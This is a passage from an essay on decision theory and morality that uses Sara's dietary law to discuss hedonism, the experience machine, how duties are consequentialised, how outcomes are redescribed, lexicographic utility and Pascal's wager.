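The researchers included the fruit choice as a check because they expected little besides enjoyment to affect it. Careless answers would have produced disagreements there too, but there were very few disagreements.

The two concert questions are the closest to Sara's case, since each sets something enjoyable against something people might think they ought to do. More people sacrificed expected happiness for the birthday than for the concert, but in the question about a duty, more sacrificed it for the concert. These respondents expected to be happier if they did their duty and said they would go to the concert anyway, which looks more like the weakness of will Sara would show if she ate the forbidden meal. The survey therefore supports the claim that people choose against happiness, but it doesn't show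 that they usually do so for the sake of morality.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect other parts of their lives. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding 11 other considerations raised this to 41%. Happiness was by far the best single predictor, followed by a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. "Spirituality" made no clear difference across the ten choices combined, but none of them involved a religious law, so we can infer little from this about people like Sara.

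These respondents may also have been making mistakes. Other researchers have suggested that people choose badly because they give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. That could explain some of the preference for money, which was stronger in respondents' choices than in their predictions of happiness in every question that involved it. But only 7% of the students said that any disagreement between their choices and predictions was a mistake, and 23% said they would regret it. They could be wrong about themselves. But the cold-water students chose the trial they remembered as less painful, whereas someone who predicts that sleep will make her happier and still chooses the money is going against her own prediction, so an error in the prediction can't explain her choice.

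The survey was also limited because its choices were hypothetical and it asked people to predict their happiness, which is not the same as summing instant utilities. The results also depended on the wording. In Denver, choices went against predicted happiness 17% of the time and against predicted "life satisfaction" 11% of the time, presumably because people include more of what they care about when they judge whether a life is satisfying.

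### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick had used a more extreme choice to make the same point. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. You might believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you were floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

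The machine could give Sara a lifetime of delicious permitted meals and the contentment of never having broken her law. If keeping the law matters to her only because of how it feels, she has every reason to plug in. But if she wants to actually keep it, the machine gives her only the belief that she has kept it.

A refusal might have other causes, such as distrust of the machine or attachment to the life one already has. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to say whether they would return to reality. About half preferred to stay when he told them little about their real lives, and most did when the real life was in a prison. If everybody valued reality above all experience, many more should have wanted to leave, so refusals in Nozick's original case are probably due in part to people's preference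 for the life they know. Still, anyone who would leave a pleasant machine for an unknown life counts against the claim that everyone wants only good experiences, even if half the others would stay.

### Is Sara only avoiding guilt?

Psychological hedonism is the view that people are ultimately motivated only by their own pleasure and pain. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a mother who accepts hardship for her children and a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. A psychological hedonist must say that these women wrongly believe they will be better off, or that nobody knowingly makes such a choice. The hedonist will say that Sara goes hungry to avoid feeling guilty.

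Sara's score of 8 for the forbidden evening already includes the guilt. The hedonist can answer that no real person is like this. The guilt might be worse than Sara admits, or she might overestimate it. To separate guilt from the law itself, we can imagine offering her a pill that would prevent any guilt and make her forget the meal by morning. If she only wants to avoid guilt, she should take the pill and enjoy her dinner. But the pill doesn't help if she thinks she ought to keep the law, because she would still be breaking it.

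Suppose she refuses the pill. The hedonist may say that the thought of taking it upsets her, and that she refuses in order to escape this feeling. He can explain any choice this way. Unless he can detect the feeling apart from the choice, "she chose what pleased her most" just means "she chose what she preferred", and psychological hedonism is true only by definition. This is one reason to record pleasure and pain as they happen, as the cold-water experiment did. Its dial readings showed that people don't always choose the less painful option, although they don't show that anyone was aiming at something other than comfort.

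Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave an older reply in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1729). Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, quote his claim that we delight in things "because we have particular affections towards them". In the same way, Sara would feel guilty because she already cares about the law, and a person with no regard for it would feel no guilt. This is a good point about where guilt comes from, but it doesn't refute the hedonist. A man might learn to respect a law as a child and, as an adult, keep it only because he can't bear the guilt. Whether he would take the pill is better evidence of his motive than the origin of his guilt.

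A hedonist could also claim that it's irrational to want anything except pleasure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that any fault would lie in the person's goals, not in how she pursues them. Its example is someone in an abusive relationship who badly wants to please her partner. We can say that she should have different desires and still agree that her actions serve the ones she has. Likewise, a critic of Sara's law can give her a utility function without approving of the law.

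The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between sympathy and commitment in *Rational Fools* (1977). If hearing about the torture of others makes you sick, your concern for them is sympathy, because their suffering lowers your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you are acting from commitment. Sen considered sympathy egoistic in one way, since helping others also makes you feel better.

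Suppose there is one permitted dinner left and Sara gives it to a hungry colleague, so that the pleasure of her own evening drops to 2. If the thought of his hunger would have spoiled her dinner and brought the evening down to 1, a pleasure-seeker with the same feelings would also have given it away. If she would have enjoyed the dinner at the usual 5, she gave up 3 points of pleasure, and her gift would be a good example of commitment if pleasure were the same as welfare. But Sen defined commitment as choosing what one believes will bring less welfare than an available alternative, so whether Sara's gift counts also depends on whether she thinks that generosity, or faithfulness to a law, makes her own life go better. Her VNM utility function can represent her preference in either case.

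### When the pleasure depends on the desire

Even people who want to be guided by their own satisfaction can't always work out their utilities from it. Kusser and Spohn argue that this is because, as Butler noticed, how much we enjoy something often depends on how much we wanted it. A woman may be miserable about one pregnancy and delighted by another two years later, because this time she wanted a baby. If two men who support different teams watch the same touchdown on television, one is thrilled and the other gets nervous.

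Suppose a student is deciding whether to train as a nurse and cares only about whether the work will satisfy her. Satisfaction has a utility of 10 for her, and its absence 0. Normally she would estimate the chance of satisfaction and multiply it by 10, so a 40% chance would give nursing a utility of 4. But suppose the chance depends on how much she wants to be a nurse. It is 80% if nursing has a utility of at least 5 for her, and 20% if it has less. Then she can't calculate the utility of nursing without already knowing whether it is at least 5.

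Kusser and Spohn express the problem as an equation with the same unknown on both sides. Write *x* for the utility of an option, *i* for the value the person places on it for its own sake, *P*(*x*) for the chance that it will satisfy her if she wants it to degree *x*, and *s* and *d* for the utilities of being satisfied and dissatisfied. Then

*x* = *i* + *P*(*x*)*s* + [1 − *P*(*x*)]*d*.

For the student, *i* and *d* are 0 and *s* is 10, so *x* = 10*P*(*x*). This has two solutions, 2 and 8, because *P*(2) is 20% and *P*(8) is 80%. If she could instead take an office job worth 5, she should become a nurse when her utility for nursing is 8 and take the office job when it is 2. Both values are consistent, and her wish to be satisfied doesn't determine which one she should start from.

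For other people there may be no solution, because some things are enjoyable only when one doesn't want them too much. If we swap the student's two chances, a utility below 5 leads to a calculated value of 8, and a utility of 5 or more leads to a calculated value of 2. The calculated value therefore always differs from the utility she starts with.

Kusser and Spohn argue that the student's beliefs about how she will feel cause the same trouble, even if utility just is expected satisfaction and she needs no separate desire. Whether someone enjoys a party or is bored by it may depend on which they expect, so they would have to know what they expect before they could work out what to expect.

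Kusser and Spohn use the equation to describe how desires should change with experience. If someone still longs for rock 'n' roll but it no longer thrills her, her desire and her satisfaction no longer match, and she has a reason to look for something else to want, though the equation doesn't determine what. They don't recommend solving the equation to make decisions, because we rarely know how satisfying a way of life would be if we wanted it more, and we can't simply decide to want it.

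A person can't derive all of their preferences by first finding out how much pleasure each option would bring. This doesn't show a mistake in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which starts from a person's preferences between lotteries with fixed probabilities. Training as a nurse isn't yet a lottery of that kind, because the student's own preference changes the odds.

Sara avoids the problem when she refuses forbidden food, because she decides by the law and doesn't need to estimate how satisfied she will be. She may well feel content afterwards at having kept it. But if she justified keeping the law by that contentment alone, she would face the same problem as the student, because she will feel content only if she already cares about the law.

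## World states, and how duties are written into them

Sara follows a dietary law, so she cares about what happens during dinner as well as how things stand afterwards. A world state is a description of the whole world at one moment. The world state the next morning, when the plates are clean, might contain no trace of whether her dinner was permitted. She would normally remember, but a pill could erase the memory. If outcomes were world states, her utility function might have to give a permitted dinner and a forbidden one the same number, and then it couldn't represent the preference that matters most to her.

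Other moral concerns get lost in the same way. Two brothers may each have $50 because each earned it, or because one earned $100 and the other stole half. A man in a prison cell may or may not have committed the crime. A borrowed book on the borrower's shelf looks the same whether or not he promised to return it by yesterday.

The usual remedy is to let an outcome be a world history, meaning the whole course of events, including who did what and why. The philosopher Seth Lazar writes in *Duty and Doubt* that outcomes in standard decision theory cover the world's past as well as its future, and include the fact that the agent performed the act. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows this because it doesn't restrict what an outcome contains.

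Someone who knew the position of every particle the next morning could perhaps work out what Sara had eaten the evening before. But her preference would still be about that evening, and the particles would only be evidence of what happened then.

### Eating by mistake

Suppose a kitchen assures Sara that a meal is permitted, she eats it, and the kitchen was wrong. If she thinks forbidden food defiles whoever eats it, this may be as bad as eating it knowingly. If she thinks the law requires obedience, an honest mistake may hardly count as a breach. The axioms are consistent with either view, but the one she takes affects what she should do.

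We gave the permitted meal a utility of 1, no meal 0.9 and the forbidden meal 0. Let the 0 now stand for eating forbidden food knowingly, and write *m* for the utility of eating it by mistake. The unlabelled meal with an 80% chance of being permitted then has an expected utility of

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × *m*.

Sara refused this meal when *m* was 0. She should accept it if *m* is above 0.5. At 0.6, for example, the meal is worth 0.92 and going hungry is worth 0.9.

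But someone who knowingly accepts a one-in-five risk isn't simply mistaken when the meal turns out to be forbidden. Lazar makes this point about killing in war. He thinks a soldier's killing of an innocent person is more wrongful the more likely it was, when she acted, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk shows less respect for the victim. Sara might similarly give 0.6 to a forbidden meal eaten at a 5% risk and 0.3 to one eaten at a 20% risk. Taking the 5% risk is then worth 0.98 and taking the 20% risk is worth 0.86, so she accepts the first and refuses the second, as she did before we separated mistakes from deliberate breaches. The descriptions of her outcomes now include the risk she took, which causes a technical problem later on.

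### Turning a duty into a preference

Consequentialists hold, roughly, that the right act is the one with the best outcome, while deontologists think an act can be wrong even when its outcome would be best. Lazar's examples of such acts include breaking a promise in order to stop other people from breaking more promises, and killing one person so that his organs can save five.

A deontologist's duties can be written as a ranking of outcomes, which philosophers call "consequentialising". We describe each outcome as a history detailed enough to show who did what, and then give a low place in the agent's ranking to the histories in which she breaks her duty.

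Suppose Anna can kill one person to prevent other people from killing two. A utilitarian who counts every killing as −1 compares −1 with −2 and tells her to kill. Anna follows a different rule, under which a killing she commits counts as −10 and anyone else's counts as −1. Her friend Ben is watching and follows the same rule.

| History | Anna's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Anna kills one person | −10 | −1 |
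| Anna refuses, and others kill two people | −2 | −2 |

Anna refuses to kill, as her duty requires, and she ranks the history in which she refuses above the one in which she kills. Ben shares her moral code but ranks the two histories the other way round. Their utilities are agent-relative, so the number assigned to a history depends on whose utility it is. Lazar recommends this approach and also applies it to special obligations. Everyone has a strong reason to save a drowning boy, but the boy's father has a stronger one.

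Ben's ranking implies that he should hope Anna does what their code forbids her to do. He may accept this, since fewer people would die. If he doesn't, his utility function needs another term for wrongs that his friends commit.

The −10 can be outweighed, so Anna would kill one person to prevent eleven other killings. This may be what some opponents of consequentialism want. The philosopher David Lewis thought consequentialism "all wrong as everyday ethics" but right as a limiting case. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, takes this to mean that duty and honour matter less than the lives of thousands or millions of innocent people. With −5,000 in place of −10, Anna would kill only to prevent more than 5,000 killings. A large negative number is not enough to represent someone who would never kill, however many killings it would prevent. Such a person must also decide what to do when an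 act only might kill, a problem that Lee-Stronach treats formally in *Morality, Uncertainty*.

Recording who acted in each world state isn't always enough to capture a duty. Suppose Sara could eat one forbidden meal tonight and so prevent herself from eating two next week. If each of her own breaches counts as −10, she should eat tonight. If her law forbids her to break it now, whatever she may do later, her ranking must also give special weight to breaches at the moment of choice. But then next week she will rank the same two histories differently, because the special weight will fall on the later breaches.

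Nolan finds something strange in combining a morality like Anna's with expected utility, because a rational person always maximises a quantity we call value, yet a moral person must sometimes refuse to produce the most moral value. The strangeness mostly goes away if we distinguish the two meanings of "value". Anna's −10 records her preferences between histories and gambles, and doesn't imply that the world is ten times worse off when she is the killer. Many philosophers need such a combination. Nolan cites a 2009 survey in which fewer than 24% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, while standard decision theory is widely accepted, at least as a useful model.

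Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, argue that standard decision theory can accommodate some plausible rivals to consequentialism, but that some variations of those rivals fit less easily. They conclude that standard decision theory isn't exclusively consequentialist, though it isn't necessarily neutral between ethical theories either. They also ask whether a model that gives the right verdicts may still leave out the motives of the people it describes.

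I think this second worry is justified, at least if we want to understand people as well as predict them. Anna may refuse because her victim has a right to live, or because she doesn't want to be a killer, and the −10 is the same in both cases. More generally, two moral theories can allow exactly the same acts for different reasons. Dietrich and List, in *What matters and how it matters* (2017), call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", where deontic content means a theory's verdicts about which acts are allowed.

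### Permission to do less than the best

Lazar thinks that Colyvan and colleagues overlook the feature of deontology that is hardest to model, which is that it often permits people to do less than the best. In one of his examples, he has the last ticket to a play, and somebody else would enjoy the play a little more than he would. Giving the ticket away would be better, but he is permitted to keep it.

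A single ranking can't express this permission if people must always choose the highest option. Giving away the ticket ranks above keeping it, so keeping it would be wrong. If we rank them equally, we lose the judgement that giving is better. An example that Lazar takes from Frances Kamm shows that the trouble goes beyond finding the right numbers:

- You may go golfing rather than save a drowning child at great risk to yourself.
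- You may save the child at that risk rather than keep an appointment.
- You may not go golfing rather than keep the appointment.

If "may be chosen over" meant "ranks at least as high as", golf would rank at least as high as the rescue, and the rescue at least as high as the appointment. By transitivity, golf would then rank at least as high as the appointment, so you would be allowed to skip the appointment to play golf.

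Lazar keeps expected utility as a measure of how good acts are, but drops the rule that one must maximise it. In the version he calls COST, an act is permissible if no other act is expected to be better. It is also permissible if every better act would either require an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or be better only because of what she herself gains. Under this rule, you may play golf instead of risking your life in a rescue, but not instead of keeping an appointment, because keeping it means giving up only a game.

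This limit matters more for representing a moral code than for representing a person. Suppose Sara's law praises people who fast on certain extra days but doesn't require it, and on those days she would rather have lunch. Her VNM utility is therefore higher for lunch than for fasting. Her belief that fasting would be more admirable affects her utilities only if it affects her preferences. Another member of her community may prefer to fast, and the same law permits both utility functions.

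### Believing in a command and caring about it

Sara's conviction that she must not eat certain food may combine a factual belief, that God forbids it, with the value she places on obeying God. The two can vary separately, so she might doubt that God forbids the food but still care enormously about obeying God.

To see how they combine, we can start from the pleasure scores of 5 for the permitted meal, 2 for no meal and 8 for the forbidden meal, and use them as utilities for the comfort of each evening. If God gave the law, eating the forbidden meal also involves disobedience, for which we subtract *D*. If *q* is the probability Sara gives to God's having commanded the law, her expected utility for the forbidden meal is

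8 − *qD*.

This resembles the idea in Makins (2025) that preference is a compromise between self-interest and moral commitment, but here a factual probability also affects the result.

Suppose *q* is 75% for Sara and *D* is 44. Her cousin is more sceptical, with a *q* of only 25%, but she would find disobedience three times as terrible, with a *D* of 132. In both cases *qD* is 33, and the forbidden meal has an expected utility of −25. An interviewer who offered each woman a gamble between the permitted and the forbidden meal would find both indifferent to going hungry at a 90% chance of the permitted one:

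0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−25) = 2.

They will make the same choice in every gamble over these three meals, so we can't tell from watching them eat that one is a believer and the other mostly isn't.

New evidence could distinguish Sara from her cousin. If both became certain that the law came from God, the utility of the forbidden meal would drop to −36 for Sara and −124 for her cousin. Sara would then need about a 93% chance of the permitted meal to prefer the gamble to hunger, and her cousin about 98%. But this comparison assumes that comfort has the same value for each woman whether or not God gave the law. If Sara became certain and also stopped caring much about hunger, her cutoff would rise for a reason unrelated to *D*.

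Economists often try to measure beliefs through bets, which raises the same difficulty. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives the example of a political expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no prize would be worth anything to her if it happened. Her bets on his victory therefore don't reveal how likely she thinks it is.

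Baccelli also discusses a Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one version, he thinks the operation has a two-thirds chance of success, but if she dies he will abandon worldly concerns for prayer and meditation, and money will be a burden to him. He would therefore rather have a prize that he receives only if something impossible happens than one that he receives if she dies. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he thinks her death less likely than an impossible event.

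This problem is severe for a bet on whether God gave Sara's law, even if someone could settle the bet. Like Mr Smith, she might have little use for winnings in a world where she was sure of God's commands. Her willingness to bet depends on her probability that God gave the law, multiplied by what the prize would be worth to her if he did. A probability of 75% and a prize worth 1 give the same product as a probability of 25% and a prize worth 3.

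Baccelli concludes that a complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. We could also ask Sara what she believes, although her answer might not match the belief she acts on. The distinction between *q* and *D* is useful to someone who wants to change her mind. A historian who shows that a text is a forgery gives her a reason to lower *q*, while someone who argues that no command is worth a night of hunger is trying to lower *D*.

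### A coin toss between two children

Describing outcomes more fully makes room for convictions, and it can also reconcile an axiom with preferences that seem to break it. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of a parent who has one car to give away. She finds giving it to her son exactly as good as giving it to her daughter, but she would rather toss a fair coin than choose either child outright.

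Write *S* for the son getting the car and *D* for the daughter getting it. Since *D* ∼ *S*, the independence axiom requires

½*D* + ½*S* ∼ ½*S* + ½*S*.

The left side is the coin toss and the right side is *S*. The parent should therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the car to her son, but she prefers the toss. Her preference doesn't seem foolish, because the toss gives each child an equal chance.

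We can include the coin toss in the description of its outcomes. Let *S*′ be the history in which the son gets the car by winning a fair toss, and *D*′ the history in which the daughter does. The parent might assign a utility of 1 to *S* and *D*, where she chooses the child herself, 1.1 to *S*′ and *D*′, and 0 to no car. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.1, so she prefers it to choosing a child without violating independence, which doesn't require *S* and *S*′ to be equally good.

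Suppose the toss comes with a 2% risk that neither child gets a car. With these numbers, it is still worth 0.98 × 1.1 = 1.078, so she should prefer it to giving the car away outright, and should keep preferring it until the risk reaches about 9%. On another reading in the essay, fairness only breaks ties, and she wouldn't sacrifice any chance of a car for it. We can find out which reading fits her by asking whether she would accept the 2% risk.

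### Can redescription excuse any preference?

If people may redescribe outcomes whenever their preferences seem to break an axiom, their preferences will never break one. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem with the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. These preferences are circular, but we can remove the circle by treating staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice as different outcomes. Staying at home without cowardice then ranks at the top, and staying at home as a coward ranks at the bottom.

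Maurice has a reason for his distinction. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, contrasts him with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, and can say only that he hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, his preferences run in a straight line too:

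Fiat instead of Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat instead of Volkswagen.

Anyone can use this recipe on any circle. Transitivity then rules nothing out, and calling a person consistent tells us nothing about her preferences.

Broome replies that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another version lets us distinguish them but requires the person to be indifferent between them unless such a difference exists. Cowardice plausibly makes staying at home worse, so Maurice can count it as a different outcome. Herb can't do the same with Fiat shares, because the identity of the other company on offer doesn't make them worse for someone who wants only money. The parent can appeal to fairness to justify a distinction.

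Broome's rule solves the problem, but it first requires a judgement about which preferences are rational. David Hume held that no preference is irrational in itself unless it rests on a false judgement, and many decision theorists follow him in requiring only that preferences be consistent. Suppose two stews taste alike and are equally nourishing, but one contains forbidden stock. A critic might deny that this gives Sara any reason to prefer the other stew, and on Broome's rule he could then treat the two stews as the same outcome. To defend her, we would have to argue that it's rational to care about religious law, and the theory would no longer be neutral between preferences based on appetite and those based on religion.

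Applying the rule can be difficult even without religion. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having refused to visit real ones. To decide whether this feeling makes staying at home a different outcome, we must know whether it changes the value of staying at home. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice may rationally distinguish the outcomes, which is what we were trying to decide.

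The philosopher James Dreier suggested a test that relies more on Maurice's own attitudes. Maurice can keep his distinction if he really cares about the relation between staying at home and the option he refused. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that we can't tell in advance which relation to check. Another traveller might have the same circular preferences because going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Testing how she feels about refusing mountains would miss her reason. Mamou argues instead that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate.

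Mamou's view suits convictions better than Broome's because it requires only that Sara care about the difference between the two stews. But it also makes it easier for people to invent distinctions after the fact. I think the best protection is to fix the description before looking at the choices and then use it for many of them. We used the parent's 1.1, for example, to work out how much risk she should accept for a fair toss. If Herb really minds having turned down Volkswagen, he should be willing to pay to have Volkswagen removed from the list before he buys Fiat. If he won't pay a cent, that is good evidence that he has only relabelled his circular preferences. Filipović prefers to give up fine redescription and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains but not others.

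### When an outcome mentions its own lottery

Even a sincere redescription can cause a mathematical problem. The axioms apply to every lottery over the listed outcomes, so the parent must rank a lottery that gives *S*′ with probability 0.9 and *D*′ with probability 0.1. But *S*′ means that the son won a fair toss, and a fair toss doesn't give him a 90% chance. She could imagine a 90% reliable report that her son has already won, but then the 90% measures her trust in the report rather than his chance of winning the toss.

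Sara has the same difficulty if she distinguishes forbidden meals by the risk she took. "A forbidden meal eaten at a 5% risk" can't result from a choice that carries a 20% risk. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "staying at home after refusing Rome", because staying at home would then mean refusing mountaineering, not Rome.

Both the standard gamble and the proof use such impossible lotteries to construct utilities. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* therefore warns that the theorem assumes the source of the probabilities doesn't matter to the person. We may still be able to write down numbers that fit the parent's choices, as we did with 1.1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such numbers exist, or that only the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

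Lazar is less troubled by this because he doesn't derive utilities from preferences between gambles. He thinks we can judge how strongly our reasons support each outcome, multiply by its probability and add the results. This allows outcomes to mention risk, but his utilities are moral judgements from the start, and they need defending. Another solution uses axioms that don't require the impossible lotteries. The mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed such a theory, which also changes what utility is a function of.

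### Utility without whole worlds

Bolker and Jeffrey assign utility to events, such as "Sara eats the unlabelled meal". An event needn't settle everything about the world. If *A* and *B* can't both happen, the utility of "*A* or *B*" is the average of their utilities weighted by their probabilities:

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*U*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*U*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

Suppose there is a 38% chance that Sara eats the meal and it is permitted, a 2% chance that she eats it and it is forbidden, and a 60% chance that she doesn't eat it. If the first two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0, eating the meal has a utility of 0.38/0.40, or 0.95, as before. "The son wins the toss" is also an event, and its probability is whatever the parent gives it, so she needn't rank a fair toss that favours her son. However, the probabilities and utilities are less unique than in von Neumann and Morgenstern's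 theory. The same preferences can fit more than one set of probabilities, which makes it even harder to separate Sara's belief from what she values.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses this theory to argue against what he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent has a utility function that assigns a number to each world. The function must also be computable, meaning a program can calculate its value as precisely as we like.

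Demski stays close to standard expected utility theory, though his title suggests a bigger break. He objects to making complete physical worlds the starting point. If a world is a list of particle positions, defining a utility function for Sara requires identifying the dinner, the law and her knowledge of the law from those positions. Sara can't do this, but she can easily say that she prefers a permitted dinner to a forbidden one, and the theory of events can treat dinners as being as basic as quarks.

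His objection to computability uses a button that a person can press on any day, forever. Pressing it at any time is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that checks a history day by day can return 10 when it finds a press, but it can never safely return −10, because a press may still come the next day. A person doesn't need to compute this utility if she can estimate the chance that she will ever press the button. She lowers her estimate each day that she doesn't press it, and her expected utility falls with it.

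A reviewer of Demski's essay agrees that tying preferences to physics is a real problem, but thinks his solution is incomplete because we would still need to know what language to describe events in and how their utilities should change as we learn more. The reviewer also doubts that we need utility functions that no program can compute. The button example hardly matters for Sara's dinners, which end the same evening.

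The question of language matters to Sara. Suppose a laboratory grows meat from the cells of a forbidden animal without killing one. Her list contains permitted and forbidden meals, and she doesn't yet know where this one belongs, even if she knows exactly how the meat was made. Before she can rank the meal, she has to decide what her law is about, perhaps the animal, its death, or obedience to an authority that has yet to rule.

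## Sacred values, infinite stakes and the continuity axiom

So far Sara has accepted small risks of breaking her law. She ate the unlabelled meal with a 95% chance of being permitted and refused the one with an 80% chance. Suppose she now becomes stricter and refuses any meal with any chance of being forbidden, though she still prefers a permitted dinner to going hungry. Psychologists call a value sacred or protected if a person won't trade it for any amount of money or comfort. No ordinary utility function fits Sara's new preferences.

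To see why, put no meal at 0 and the permitted meal at 1. The forbidden meal then has some negative utility, −*W*. If a meal has a probability *e* of being forbidden, its expected utility is

(1 − *e*) × 1 − *e* × *W* = 1 − *e*(1 + *W*).

Sara refuses the meal if this is below 0, which happens when *W* is greater than 1/*e* − 1. If she refuses a risk of one in 100, *W* is more than 99. If she refuses a risk of one in a million, *W* is more than 999,999. She refuses at every *e* above 0, however small, so no finite *W* is large enough. The earlier Sara, with her 90% cutoff, had a *W* of 9.

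Sara isn't indifferent between dinner and hunger, so we can't avoid the problem by giving the permitted meal and no meal the same utility, even though the slightest risk would then make hunger the better option.

Sara violates continuity, which requires that some small enough risk of the forbidden meal be worth taking for a permitted one. Many people reject the axiom in other cases too, saying they would never accept a gamble that gives them either $10 or death. Defenders of the axiom reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, although a car might kill them on the way. Sara faces a similar reply, because labels are sometimes wrong and she would starve if she refused every meal with any chance of being forbidden.

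### Two numbers instead of one

The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out in 1952 what happens to expected utility without continuity. Each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one. To compare two lotteries, we calculate the expected value of the first number for each, and compare the expected values of the second number only if the first are equal. This is called a lexicographic ranking, because dictionaries order words the same way, going to the second letter only when the first letters match.

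Sara needs two numbers. The first is −1 for a breach of the law and 0 otherwise, and the second can be her pleasure score.

| Option | Law | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted meal | 0 | 5 |
| No meal | 0 | 2 |
| Forbidden meal | −1 | 8 |
| Meal with a 5% risk of being forbidden | −0.05 | 5.15 |
| Meal with a one-in-a-million risk | −0.000001 | 5.000003 |

The strict Sara prefers the permitted meal to going without a meal because the two tie on the law and the meal is more comfortable. She prefers going without a meal to the remaining three options because it is better on the law, however comfortable they are. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

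Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) defends this way of representing moral priorities, using the example of a life that no number of mild headaches can outweigh. On his reading, a headache doesn't count until people have taken proper precautions against a death, but the death isn't infinitely worse than the headache.

Sara's choices determine the first number except for its zero and unit, as they would a VNM utility. They determine the second number less well, because we can add any multiple of the first to it without changing her choices. Adding 100 times the first number, for example, lowers the forbidden meal's comfort score from 8 to −92 and leaves the other two meals' scores unchanged. Two lotteries that tie on the law get the same addition, so their order on comfort stays the same. An observer who knew all of Sara's choices therefore couldn't tell whether she would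 enjoy forbidden food.

The second number also rarely matters, because it decides only between options with exactly the same expected breach, and such ties almost never occur outside examples. Suppose two kitchens both have a record of three mistakes in 10,000 meals, and one cooks better. Their true risks are unlikely to be identical, so Sara should look for further signs of which is safer, such as a more careful dishwasher, before she considers the food. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* describes this as a duty to keep thinking. The most plausible exception it offers is someone choosing between two online sock auctions that close at the same moment, who runs out of time before finding any difference that matters more than the socks.

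Even if Sara goes hungry, she risks breaking her dietary law, because she might faint and a stranger might revive her with forbidden soup. If every option carries some such risk, she will choose whichever minimises it, and her comfort will never affect her choice. In practice she would then behave like someone with an ordinary VNM utility function that depends only on whether she keeps the law.

### Infinite utility and Pascal's wager

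It may seem simpler to keep one number and let it be infinite. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that people unsure whether God exists should try to believe. Suppose belief brings infinite happiness if God exists, and costs some finite amount of worldly pleasure if he doesn't. For any probability *p* above 0, belief has an expected utility of

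*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × (a finite number) = ∞.

If disbelief has only a finite utility either way, belief wins, however small *p* is.

Half of infinity is still infinity, and this creates a problem for Pascal's wager. Suppose someone tosses a coin and tries to believe only if it lands heads. This has an expected utility of ½*p* × ∞, which is infinite, so it is exactly as good as trying to believe straight away. Going out for a beer is just as good, since there is some tiny chance that a person who does so will end up a believer. Every act with some chance of salvation has the same infinite expected utility, so the argument gives no reason to prefer trying to believe over going for a beer. Alan Hájek makes this objection in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003).

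The same thing happens if Sara gives the forbidden meal a utility of −∞. She will refuse every risky meal as long as she can go hungry safely. But if she must choose between a kitchen with a 5% risk and one with a 20% risk, she has no reason to prefer the first, because both have an expected utility of −∞, as does a meal she knows is forbidden. Martin Smith gives a medical example. A patient will die without treatment, and any of three drugs would cure him, but the first has a 20% risk of a fatal reaction, the second a 1% risk and the third a minute risk. The doctor should obviously use the third. If death has infinite disutility, however, all three drugs are equally good, and no better than leaving the patient to die.

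Lee-Stronach (2018) points out in *Morality Under Risk* that expected utility theory permits any option unless another has higher expected utility. If all the doctor's options tie at −∞, the theory therefore permits them all, whereas one might describe the doctor as facing a dilemma in which every option is wrong.

Infinite utility violates independence as well as continuity. Sara would be indifferent between the forbidden meal for certain and an even chance of the forbidden or the permitted meal, even though she prefers the permitted meal. The man who didn't care whether his chance of winning was one in a million or certain violated independence in the same way, and Pascal's bettor shares his preferences.

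Assigning a breach a utility of −∞ also makes two breaches no worse than one, because −∞ doubled is −∞. If another commandment promised Sara an infinite reward, an act that might earn the reward but might also break her dietary law would have an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

### A very large finite weight

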